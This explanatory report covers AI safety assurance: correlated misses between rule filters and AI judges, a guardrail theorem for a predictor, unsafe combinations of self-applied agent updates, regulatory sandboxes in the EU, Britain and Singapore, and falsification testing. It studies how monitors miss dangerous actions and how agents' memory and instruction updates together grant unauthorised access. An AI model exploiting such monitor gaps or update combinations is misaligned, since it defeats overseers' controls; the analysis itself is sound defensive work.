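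Yang ran a test of this kind on 560 dangerous actions. A layer of fixed rules, which looked for patterns in the text of each action, missed 13.4% of them, and one AI judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both layers would miss about 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3%. But two AI judges that each missed 10.5% both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Judges from different companies did not do noticeably better. Adding a second AI judge still helps, but much less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

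A layer's score on its own is also weak evidence of what it adds to the other layers. Yang's extended rules missed 20% fewer dangerous actions than the original rules, but the extension caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

The encouraging result for rules and judges has limits. Yang detected no dependence between them, which is weaker than showing independence. Before collecting the final set of judgments, Yang had set a standard for calling two layers independent, and no pair met it. The correlations between the rules and the judges ranged from about −0.04 to +0.04, and at the telephone company's miss rates, even a correlation of 0.04 would mean five times the permitted disclosures. Nobody in the study was adapting their actions to get past the safeguards. In a collection of tasks that the rules did not cover well, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions,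 so even complete independence would only have roughly halved the dangerous actions that the judges let through.

Besides counting joint misses, testers can look for shared causes by listing everything that both layers depend on and breaking those things one at a time. The telephone company could add 100 false entries to a test copy of its list of authorised users and see whether either layer flags them. If neither does, the company has found a shared cause without waiting for it to turn up by chance, though it still has to estimate how many false entries the real list contains.

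Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the same weakness in self-driving cars. A safety system may check every manoeuvre, but if it relies on the same picture of the road as the main system, and that picture lacks a pedestrian, the check will miss the pedestrian too. Separate cameras and software would help, but both systems may still fail together when a scene is hard to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate the two systems' independence fully. Testers can still gain modest confidence in it and detect signs that it is absent.

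They solve this by not relying on independence for the most important claim. A nuclear power station has a control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers build and check to a much higher standard. The other two make it less likely that the shutdown system will be needed. The telephone company could likewise write the permission check as simple conventional software and require it to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 by itself. The filter would still be useful, but the claim would hold even if the filter added nothing.

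### An architecture defended by a theorem

Some developers hope to justify a safety architecture by proof. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI system that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. Training rewards it only for how closely its estimates match the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and starting assumptions, never for the effects of its answers. They call it "disinterested" because it should have no stake in what happens after it answers. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail estimates how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

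Because the guardrail is designed to get its estimate from the same predictor, an error in that predictor could cause both layers to fail. The safety argument therefore depends on showing that a predictor with exactly this kind of harmful error is unlikely to arise.

In the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal. The quantity *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's settings are random. The quantity *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. The theorem states that at every step of training

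probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

For example, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. The proof takes a few lines, and the paper acknowledges that the result is just algebra once one grants that *C* exists. Whether the bound is reassuring depends entirely on the values of *R* and *C*.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that the example is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because one mistaken belief, such as that flattery never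 hurts anyone, could produce thousands of them. This multiplication is therefore open to the same objection as the one for the filter and the permission check.

The case for a small *C* is that training does not reward consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. This is plausible, but training could still favour them by accident. The paper also acknowledges that its formal version of the no-reward condition is hard to test from outside. A further assumption is that even the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail, but many answers that each add a little risk could add up to a lot.

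Other assumptions concern meaning. The predictor has to distinguish "X is true" from "somebody said X", or it may imitate people instead of describing the world. Testers can check this with pairs of questions that differ only in this distinction, and with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Very different probabilities for the same claim in English and French would be evidence against the assumption.

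The paper outlines a protocol for falsifying the claim that *R* is small. Researchers would create many predictors from independent random starting points, train many of them, and record the loss of each. They would then search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute the claim.

To use this protocol, a developer would first have to state how small *R* should be, and the paper leaves bounds for particular threats to future work. A refutation could also be ambiguous. Since *R* describes predictors before training, finding dangerous ones after training might mean that either *R* or *C* is large. Sampling untrained predictors would show which, but a network with random settings will almost never have a low loss, which is probably why the paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics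 for sampling rare states.

Bengio and colleagues say that such probes can refute the claim that *R* is small but cannot certify it by themselves. A deliberate search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places, and it cannot estimate a rate because it is not a random sample. Random sampling can estimate the rate, but only crudely. If one predictor in a thousand were dangerous, a random sample of a thousand would still contain none about 37% of the time, and the argument only works if *R* is far smaller than one in a thousand. Certification would require either sampling methods that can measure very rare cases or a structural argument that dangerous predictors must be rare.

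Even complete success would cover only part of a real system, because the theorem leaves out misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, and any agent built on top of the predictor.

### Failures that belong to no single part

Many safety engineers would object to this approach. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety is a property only of a complete system in use, including its operators and the organisation around them, and that claims about a component's safety mean nothing without that context. Past accidents give this objection a lot of support. Bloomfield and Rushby list major accidents, including Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, as cases in which parts that met their requirements interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, sometimes after one part had failed.

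*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden goal can reach it together if the goal requires abilities that neither has alone. The deliberately small example shows that checking the parts can't, in general, guarantee the safety of the whole, but it doesn't show how often real combinations go wrong.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools. In one example, an update to the instructions adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and an update to the memory adds a bank account that the group may use. Either change is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

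For each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with neither, with each one alone and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the agent was safe in the first three tests, so that any failure in the fourth had to come from the combination. On one set of banking tasks, 22 of 157 such pairs failed, and on a much broader set, 19 of 1,243 did. Across three sets, they found 43 failing pairs and 18 groups of three updates that were unsafe even though every smaller combination was safe.

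The telephone company could use the same four-way test whenever it changes both the filter and the permission check, but it would soon have too many combinations to test them all. Storing 20 versions each of memory, instructions and tools produces 9,200 combinations of two or three. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. With this monitor, no more than 1.27% of combinations failed, and only 20% to 34% of proposed actions had to be checked.

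These results are a good reason to test the whole system as well as its components. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann (2026) calls for auditing whole systems in addition to testing the model. The company should state which claim each test can refute. Running the filter alone tests the claim that it misses at most 1% of forbidden requests. Running both layers on the same requests tests whether the layers are independent. Only conversations with the complete agent test the claim about disclosures.

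If both layers pass and the complete agent still discloses too many records, the claim about the agent is false regardless of the component results. Those results are still useful, because they give the engineers a reason to start with the list of assumptions that connect the layers. If one layer fails its own test while the complete agent passes, the company may keep its claim about disclosures for now, but it should stop counting that layer as a backup.

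## How AI sandboxes run in the European Union, Britain and Singapore

The EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes exist for companies that are unsure how to show that their software complies with the Act. Suppose a start-up in Lisbon has written software that ranks job applicants for employers. The Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, so the start-up will have to show that the software meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. The start-up believes the software treats men and women alike, but it does not know what evidence would satisfy a regulator or how to collect it lawfully from real applicants.

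### The European timetable

The Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. An amendment gave states another year and also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | The European Commission publishes draft rules for the sandboxes |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment to the AI Act enters into force |
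| 10 November 2026 | The Commission adopts the final rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487 |
| 4 December 2026 | The member states agree a recommendation on sandboxes of every kind |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have at least one AI sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | The requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring begin to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | The requirements for AI built into regulated products begin to apply |

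This schedule could be tight for the start-up, because an authority has three months to answer an application. If Portugal opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and the start-up applied the same day, it might not get an answer until early November 2027, a month before the requirements apply. Countries may start sooner, and the Commission encourages them to run pilots even before they formally designate the responsible authorities.

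The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI, is also allowed but not required to open a sandbox at EU level. It would take systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. When the law firm CMS described the proposed amendment, the plan was to open this sandbox in 2028, but the adopted text gives no date.

The non-binding recommendation of 4 December covers sandboxes for any kind of product. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, it asks member states to set clear terms for participants, including on liability and confidential information. It also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and for guidance on collecting and analysing the results.

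*National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) interprets the Commission's proposal for this recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If that is right, the quality of the tests affects more than the companies that take part. Before a government drops a rule because a trial went smoothly, it should check whether the trial was capable of revealing a problem.

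### Getting into an EU sandbox

Any company developing an AI system that falls under the EU's AI Act may apply to join a sandbox, according to the recitals that precede the binding articles of the Commission's implementing regulation. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page from a Norwegian service that tracks EU law, reproduces these recitals. Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the regulation, adds that the system must not be on the market yet, or must have changed so much that it needs a new check. Companies from outside the EU need an authorised representative inside it.

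Article 58 of the EU AI Act allows the start-up to apply jointly with an employer that intends to use the software. That would probably be wise, since the employer has the job applications and recruiters that a serious test would need.

The authority then compares the applicants. Under the recitals, it should consider whether a project faces unclear legal requirements or lacks a place to test, and how much other companies in the sector could learn from it. It also considers the benefit to the public, the novelty of the system and the maturity of the proposal. The novelty can be in a safety measure, so an unusual method of detecting bias would count in the start-up's favour. The authority may admit only as many participants as its staff can handle, and may focus on particular sectors for a time.

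None of these criteria concerns whether the company has made a claim that a test could refute. An authority may add its own criteria if they are reasonable and it can justify them, so it could ask applicants for such a claim. Otherwise, it could choose a company with an interesting legal question and no test plan over one with only a good test plan.

Small companies and public bodies pay nothing unless the project involves exceptional costs, which the authority must warn them about in advance. Authorities may charge larger companies the actual cost of the services. Small companies also have priority if they meet the criteria and have an office or branch in the EU. An applicant who is turned down can appeal under national law and has the right to see the file and receive reasons.

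### What the sandbox plan can contain

Before testing begins, the start-up and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. It sets out the project's objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements, along with the safeguards and support that the authority will give. The project lasts for as long as its complexity and scale justify, and the authority can extend it.

The "methodology" in a plan could be as little as a promise that officials will advise the start-up on how to assess bias, or it could include a falsification test. For example, the start-up might claim that, among applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified, its software's rejection rate for women is at most two percentage points higher than for men. To test this, it would run the software on applications from 2,000 qualified women and 2,000 qualified men, and withdraw the claim if the gap was 4.5 points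 or more. If the true gap is exactly two points and the software rejects about a fifth of the men, a gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time.

Even this test would be fairly weak. If the true gap were four points, twice the limit, the test would still fail to refute the claim about 65% of the time. The authority would need to know that before agreeing to the plan, because the start-up could later describe the result as a pass in a government sandbox.

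Getting the applications is a legal problem as well as a practical one. The Act allows companies in a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop certain systems in the public interest. Companies' other duties under data protection law still apply, according to the Act's recitals as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter. A hospital might benefit from this provision, but hiring software probably falls outside it, so the start-up would need another legal basis, such as the applicants' consent.

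### Testing on real applicants

A sandbox may include tests in real-world conditions. The sandbox plan must then include a separate plan for those tests, covering where they take place, who takes part, how long they last and how the start-up monitors them. The authority and the start-up must also agree on safeguards for the applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights.

The start-up could test on real applicants without joining a sandbox. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* permits this for high-risk uses such as hiring, and since 2 August 2026 the Act's new *Article 60a* has let member states allow it for some other kinds of regulated products. The sandbox mainly adds the authority's guidance and some protection from fines, so a company that is confident about the law may see little reason to join, even if its product needs testing.

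Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires freely given, informed consent for tests outside a sandbox. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the rules as they stood before the July amendment. Under that text, people can leave the test at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. The company must also tell them how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. The authorities can carry out unannounced inspections.

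These protections are sensible, and an authority would do well to ask for similar ones in a sandbox, but they make the results harder to interpret. Applicants who expect the software to treat them unfairly may be the ones who refuse to take part, and the test would then understate the problem. If people have their data deleted, the start-up's earlier use of the data remains valid, but another team can no longer check those cases. The plan should at least require the start-up to record how many people refused and how many withdrew.

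The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) raises the more basic problem that tests in fields like healthcare and employment harm individuals when they go badly. A good candidate could miss out on a job because of an experiment. The start-up could avoid most of this harm by letting recruiters decide as usual without seeing the software's ranking, then comparing their decisions with it. This would measure the software's bias safely, but it would not show whether busy recruiters who could see the ranking would bother to read the applications at the bottom.

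### Liability, fines and suspension

If the test harms someone, the start-up remains liable for the damage. But authorities do not impose administrative fines on it for breaking the AI Act as long as it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

The protection extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on how to comply. If the Portuguese data protection authority took no part, it could still fine the start-up for misusing applicants' data. A participant should therefore find out at the start which authorities are taking part and what each will give guidance on.

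Withholding a fine is different from waiving a rule, which Utah does in its trial of AI prescription renewals. Lawyers disagree about how far an EU authority may relax existing rules for a participant, but the AI Act tells authorities to use any discretion they have under the relevant law to support innovation.

When the authority finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the start-up has to reduce it. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the start-up's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. This power doesn't cover every refuted claim. A gap of five points between women and men would refute the start-up's claim, but the start-up could carry on by promising to retrain the software. If the authority wants the live trial to stop when such a gap is found, it should write this into the plan.

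### Leaving without an approval

At the end of the project the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons. If the start-up asks, it also receives written proof of the activities it carried out successfully. Both documents can help the start-up show that it complies with the Act.

Neither document gives the software a presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume that a product complies unless someone shows otherwise. EU law gives this advantage, for instance, to products that follow officially recognised technical standards. Europalov's text of the recitals explicitly rules it out for sandboxes and adds that leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval to sell. The authorities and independent assessors who later check the product must still take the documents "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent.

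There are good reasons to withhold the presumption. The sandbox plan may cover bias and leave out cybersecurity, while a conformity assessment covers all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The start-up may also change the software after leaving the sandbox. And if the exit report were enough to establish conformity, an authority that had given poor advice would in effect approve its own mistake.

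For hiring software, as for most high-risk uses, the Act lets the company carry out its own conformity assessment. The details of the exit report are therefore important, because the sandbox could be the only time before launch that a regulator looks closely at the start-up's tests.

Two words in the rules on these documents are ambiguous. The first is "positively". A report that the software failed a hard test may be more useful to a later assessor than a report of a smooth project, but it is unclear how anyone would take it positively into account. The second is "successfully", because a company can successfully carry out a test that its product fails. The authority could avoid this confusion by recording separately whether the start-up completed the test and whether the test refuted the claim.

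The other weakness is secrecy. The public sees an exit report only if both the company and the authority agree, and even the Commission needs the company's permission to read it. Suppose 20 companies test hiring software and five find serious bias. If only the other 15 publish their reports, readers may conclude that hiring software is generally fair. Authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, covering results, incidents and lessons. Readers could learn about the five unpublished failures there if authorities included the number of claims tested and refuted.

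### Spain's pilot

Spain created a sandbox by decree in November 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. In April 2025 it selected 12 high-risk systems in areas such as employment, biometrics and medical devices. The companies assessed their own systems against the Act's requirements, with help from officials and outside experts. The pilot ended in June 2026.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports that this experience enabled AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, to publish guidelines in December 2025. They cover topics such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. The Lisbon start-up could use them to decide what to measure and how to document it without joining the sandbox.

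The guidelines are instructions for complying with the Act, not test results for the 12 systems. Producing them was a stated purpose of the pilot from the start. A reader can learn from them how to assess the accuracy of hiring software, but not how accurate any participant's software was or whether anyone outside the company checked. The pilot looks useful as a test of whether companies could understand and apply the law's requirements, but it is much weaker as evidence that high-risk systems are safe.

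### Britain's medicines and finance regulators

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, and its regulators run sandboxes within their own fields. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started one called AI Airlock in 2024, for AI that counts as a medical device. The first products in it included software that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a system that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. One problem it studied was detecting false statements by such systems. Somebody has to compare the statements with the scans or the guidelines and count the errors, so legal advice alone could not solve that problem.

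The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* covers seven case studies, their technical and regulatory lessons, and recommended changes to the rules and support for medical AI. The MHRA notes that the report is not formal guidance, so developers cannot treat its lessons as the agency's official position.

The report also includes lessons from an independent evaluation of the programme. This is welcome, but evaluating a sandbox does not test the products in it. The evaluators could correctly find that the companies received good advice and that the agency learned a lot, even if one of the seven products were unsafe. To check a product, a second team would have to repeat its tests.

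The FCA, which ran the original regulatory sandbox, now has two AI schemes for different stages of a product's development. The Supercharged Sandbox opened in October 2025 for companies still experimenting. It gives them data, along with computing power and software from Nvidia. It is closer to a test environment than to a supervised trial, because companies can find out whether an idea works before involving customers.

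AI Live Testing is for companies that are ready to use AI in the British market. The first group, announced in December 2025, included the banks Monzo, NatWest and Santander. The companies discuss their tests with the FCA, and Advai, which specialises in testing AI, gives technical support.

Using a specialist tester is promising, but how much it contributes to safety depends on who chooses the tests. If a bank selects 200 questions for its own assistant and Advai helps score the answers, the score will be more reliable, but the questions may still be too easy. A good result is much stronger evidence if Advai writes the questions and the bank first sees them on the day of the test. The FCA could help readers judge each trial by publishing the number of attempts and failures without naming the bank.

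### Singapore's outside testers

Singapore built its scheme around outside testing. In early 2025 the country's technology and media regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing, ran a pilot that paired 16 specialist testing companies with 17 organisations that used generative AI in products or services. One of these organisations was a hospital with a tool for summarising medical reports. The testers worked with the organisations to decide what could go wrong and how to measure it.

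The foundation published a report in May 2025 with four main lessons. The first was to test for the risks that matter in each setting. The hospital has to worry about a summary that leaves out a finding, while a shop might need to test whether its chatbot offers discounts that don't exist.

The second lesson was that nobody had suitable test data ready. The teams had to use both people and AI to produce realistic cases, unusual cases and hostile ones. This is probably the most important finding for regulators, because it suggests that an authority can't simply buy a standard test and apply it to every participant. The Lisbon start-up would face the same problem, since public CV collections are unlikely to resemble the applications a Portuguese hospital receives for nursing jobs.

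The third lesson was to examine intermediate steps as well as final outputs, which is a reason to build systems whose layers testers can separate. The fourth was that testers need language models as well as people to grade large tests, because people alone are too slow. Testers have to design these AI graders carefully and compare their scores with human judgments.

These lessons about testing came from trying it on 17 real applications, and they don't measure how safe those applications were. The pilot was also voluntary, so a deployer that expected embarrassing results could have stayed out. Singapore opened a continuing version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025.

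### Legal advice or technical evidence

Critics complain that AI sandboxes mostly give legal advice and produce little technical evidence, and much of the wording of the EU's AI Act supports them. Authorities must give participants guidance on how to meet the Act's requirements, but a sandbox "may" include tests in real-world conditions. The Commission only encourages authorities to offer testing facilities or refer companies to them. According to the Act's recitals, participation should focus on issues that may create legal uncertainty.

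In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise explains that authorities will guide the examination of companies' new and complex legal questions. Spain's guidelines are similar.

There is also evidence against the criticism, because the Act offers ample support to an authority that wants to run demanding tests. It defines a sandbox as a place to develop, train, validate and test AI systems, and requires authorities to help participants identify risks and check whether remedies work. Article 58 requires the Commission's rules to ensure that sandboxes help to develop tools for measuring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the recitals, authorities should work, where appropriate, with the EU's network of testing facilities.

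Legal advice can also be necessary before a claim can be tested. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the start-up cannot test for that until somebody decides what is appropriate for hiring software. If the authority advises that a gap of more than two points between women and men would be hard to justify, that advice gives the start-up's claim the numerical limit it was missing.

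The criticism seems fair when applied to the EU rules, which guarantee participants advice but not a serious test. It seems unfair to sandboxes in general, since Singapore's pilot put testing first, although its task was easier because it did not also have to interpret a new law.

Someone could test the critics' claim by reading the first 20 exit reports that EU authorities publish and counting how many include a claim, the number of attempts and the number of failures. If 15 included all three, the criticism would be wrong, at least for published cases. If only two or three did, the defenders of sandboxes would have to explain what the testing provisions had achieved.

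### Capture and thin resources

A regulator that works closely with companies may come to share their point of view, a problem known as regulatory capture. Sandboxes increase the risk because officials may spend months helping a start-up, and if its software later turns out to be biased, the failure will reflect on their advice too. The instruction to use discretion in support of innovation also increases the risk.

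The EU's AI Act allows the authority that runs a sandbox to police the market later, so the same officials could end up judging a product they had helped to develop. Safeguards reduce this risk but do not remove it. The usual reply is that the sandbox leaves the authority's powers intact and that the exit report is not an approval. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, are also supposed to evaluate the sandboxes, and may have an independent body do it.

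A dispute in Germany shows why governments might accept this arrangement. North Rhine-Westphalia plans to be the first German state with its own AI sandbox, and its draft law separates supervision in the sandbox from later supervision of the market. In *Gerangel im Sandkasten* (2026), the legal scholar Jonas Botta supports a state sandbox but objects to this separation and to a similar division of data protection supervision. He expects conflicts over who is responsible and thinks the sandbox could produce more legal uncertainty than innovation. A start-up that followed one authority's advice might find that another disagreed.

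Botta's objection is strong when applied to what the law means but weaker when applied to whether the software passed a test, because a second opinion on test results is valuable even when it is unwelcome. To get both benefits, a single authority could interpret the law and an outside team, chosen by that authority and not by the company, could run the tests.

Thin resources matter because outside testing costs money. In the example above, distinguishing a two-point gap from a four-point gap with 95% reliability in both directions would take about 9,000 applications from each sex. If a recruiter needed three minutes to decide whether each applicant was qualified, testing one claim about one product would take about 900 hours. The start-up pays no fee, and the authority may charge larger companies only what their own projects cost, so it can't use their fees to subsidise the test.

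The Act requires member states to provide sufficient resources but does not define "sufficient". Authorities could share the expense by running joint sandboxes with other countries or using existing testing facilities. They could also accept fewer companies and test each one properly, which would be better for safety but might look worse in an annual report that measures success by the number of participants.

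Uneven resources may also lead companies to choose the most lenient sandbox, a risk the European Parliamentary Research Service warns about. Participation has the same legal effect throughout the EU wherever it takes place. The start-up could in principle look for a country where officials would accept a short document review, and receive an exit report with the same standing as one based on 18,000 applications.

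The Commission has responded with uniform selection criteria and common templates, from which authorities may depart only where strictly necessary. This will help if the exit report template has spaces for the claim, the observation that would refute it, the number of attempts and the number of failures. A template with spaces only for "activities" and "lessons learned" would make weak and strong tests look alike. Although the reports have equal legal standing, later assessors don't have to find them equally convincing. They can still discourage companies from shopping around by giving little weight to a report that leaves out the number of attempts, whichever country it comes from.

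## Building the test environment and searching for failures

To interpret the numbers of attempts and failures in an exit report, a reader also needs to know what the test environment contained and how the tester chose what to try. Twenty thousand runs in a simulator with dry floors are little evidence about wet floors, or about difficult cases if the tester tried only easy ones.

Suppose a company makes a driverless truck that moves pallets around warehouses, and claims that the truck always stays more than 2 metres from anyone on foot. Nobody should test this by sending workers in front of the truck, so most testing has to happen in a simulator, followed by a few runs with a real truck and a dummy.

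### Describing the test environment

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe a test environment in eight parts. Applied to the truck, they might look like this:

| Part | What it covers | For the truck |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exactly what is under test | Version 2 of the driving software, with its brake controller |
| Environment | The surroundings, real or modelled | A simulated warehouse with shelves, aisles and workers |
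| Boundary | What keeps the effects of the test inside | A computer with no link to any working truck |
| Inputs | What the tester can vary | Speed, load and the moment a worker steps out |
| Monitoring | What the tester measures | The positions of truck and worker throughout each run |
| Intervention | How someone can stop the test | In the real-truck runs, a switch that cuts the motor's power |
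| Records | What the tester keeps | Logs, settings and software versions |
| Residual risk | What the test leaves unexamined | Wet floors, and workers who run or fall |

A gap in one part can spoil good work in another. Singh and colleagues use the example of a warehouse robot with a gripper. A complete record of the gripper's force may be useless as evidence of safe contact if nobody kept the sensor's calibration file. Likewise, a stop command doesn't provide independent protection if it has to wait in the same software queue as the stuck command.

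Singh and colleagues also recommend separating what happened in the test from what the company wants to conclude. For example, the company may observe that the simulated truck kept its distance in all 5,000 runs. To conclude that the truck will keep its distance in customers' warehouses, the company must also assume, among other things, that the simulated brakes behave like real ones and that the runs included the situations that matter.

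### The weakest necessary evidence

To judge how far a test supports a conclusion, Singh and colleagues grade the evidence on up to fifteen dimensions, such as realistic timing and the ability to rerun the experiment. Each gets a grade of strong, moderate, weak or absent. The reviewer then picks out the dimensions that the conclusion can't do without, meaning those whose failure would invalidate the argument by itself. The conclusion can get no higher grade than the lowest of these. In symbols, if *e*(*d*) is the grade for dimension *d*, the limit for a claim *D* is

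*L*(*D*) = the minimum of *e*(*d*) over every dimension *d* that *D* needs.

If nobody can tell how good the evidence is, it counts as absent.

In one of their worked cases, an AI agent performs tasks using copies of websites and simulated tools. The agent completes most of the tasks, and someone concludes that it is safe to use with people's real accounts.

| Kind of evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
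| Observability | Strong | The tester has complete records of what the agent did |
| Reproducibility | Strong | The tester can rerun a fixed version of the tasks |
| Resistance to attack | Weak | No web page contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent |
| Transfer of consequences | Weak | The tasks left out actions that nobody can undo |
| Containment | Absent | Nothing shows that permission controls would restrain the agent on a real account |

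The conclusion therefore gets the grade "absent", and running ten times as many tasks would not change that. The company can still make the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with the test tools and permissions. To make the broader claim, it has to test the permission controls first. Even good results would only raise the grade to "weak" until the company also improved the other two dimensions, which are both weak.

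The rule seems most useful for choosing the next test. Its grades are judgements, and the result depends heavily on which dimensions the reviewer considers necessary. Singh and colleagues say that nobody may drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but the rule cannot enforce this. It can also be too generous, because an argument with four moderate links gets the same limit as an argument with one, even though it has more places to fail. Singh and colleagues allow for this by treating the result only as an upper limit. They also say that even strong grades throughout would not prove that a system is safe.

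### Assembling the tests automatically

Building a test environment takes a lot of routine work: finding suitable tests, installing them, making their data formats match and combining the results. *The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) proposes open-source software to do much of this for companies in the EU's regulatory sandboxes.

The regulator, the company and the technical experts would write their goals and constraints in a single configuration file, using a language designed for the purpose. The software would check the file for errors, look up matching tests and datasets in a catalogue, and connect them in the right order. It could then run the tests on the company's own computers or on a public supercomputer. Each group would have its own dashboard. The software would also draft a technical report in the format of the exit report and keep a tamper-evident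 log of the data, code versions, settings and results.

Buscemi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company whose street cameras warn of dangerous behaviour, such as drivers running red lights. Experts translate broad requirements into specific tests, so "absence of discriminatory behaviour" becomes a fairness audit with chosen data and measures. The software builds the test environment, and the company goes through three rounds of testing and improvement in six months. A larger simulation follows on a supercomputer.

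No one in the story states what result would count against the cameras. The configuration file would be a good place to state this. The software is meant to record every change to the file, so a regulator could see if somebody relaxed the fairness threshold after the second round.

Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't decide which questions to ask or how much weight to give the answers. It was still a proposal in 2025, although a team in Luxembourg had started to build it. The catalogue may be the hardest part, since the teams in Singapore's pilot found that nobody had suitable test data ready.

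### Turning a claim into a score

Once the environment exists, the tester has to decide what to try in it. A "pass" gives little help with this. The truck passes whether it stops 6 metres or 2.1 metres from a worker, but the second run was much closer to a failure, so similar runs are worth trying next.

A robustness score measures how close a run came to breaking the claim. For "always stay more than 2 metres away", the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2:

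score = min over time of distance(*t*) − 2.

A run with a closest distance of 6 metres scores +4, and one with 2.1 metres scores +0.1. A negative score means the truck came too close, so the run is a counterexample. Engineers call the search for a negative score "falsification".

They often write the claim in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements that change over time, because a computer can then work out the score by simple rules:

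- "Always" takes the lowest score over the period.
- "At some point" takes the highest score over the period.
- "Both A and B" takes the lower of the two scores.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.

For example, the claim "the truck slows to 0.5 metres per second within the next five seconds" gets a score of 0.5 minus the lowest speed in those five seconds.

The exact wording of a claim affects which runs refute it. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) test the claim that a simulated car's speed does not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. In one run the speed peaked at 119.6 during that period, which scores about +0.4. The car went above 120 shortly afterwards, but the claim doesn't cover that. In another run the speed reached 120.2 at 20 seconds, which scores about −0.2 and refutes the claim.

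Mixed units can distort the score when a claim has several parts. Suppose the truck must stay more than 2 metres from people and keep its forks less than 300 millimetres off the floor. A typical run might have 3 metres to spare on distance and 100 millimetres on fork height. The score is the lower number, 3, so fork height doesn't affect it until the forks are within 3 millimetres of their limit. The tester can avoid this by expressing each margin as a fraction of its limit.

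### A search in six runs

Here is a small invented example. In the simulator, a worker steps out 7.5 metres ahead of the truck and stands still. The truck starts braking half a second later. When empty, it loses 2 metres per second of speed every second, and with a full load of 1,000 kilograms it loses only 1, with values in between for lighter loads. If *v* is the speed and *a* is the rate of braking, the truck stops at a distance of

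7.5 − 0.5*v* − *v*²/(2*a*) metres from the worker.

The tester can vary the speed from 1 to 3 metres per second and the load from 0 to 1,000 kilograms. The search program receives only the scores, not the formula. It changes one input at a time, continues in the same direction if the score falls, and tries the opposite direction if it rises.

| Run | Speed (m/s) | Load (kg) | Closest distance (m) | Score |
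|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 500 | 5.17 | +3.17 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 500 | 4.17 | +2.17 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 500 | 3.00 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 250 | 3.43 | +1.43 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 750 | 2.40 | +0.40 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1,000 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

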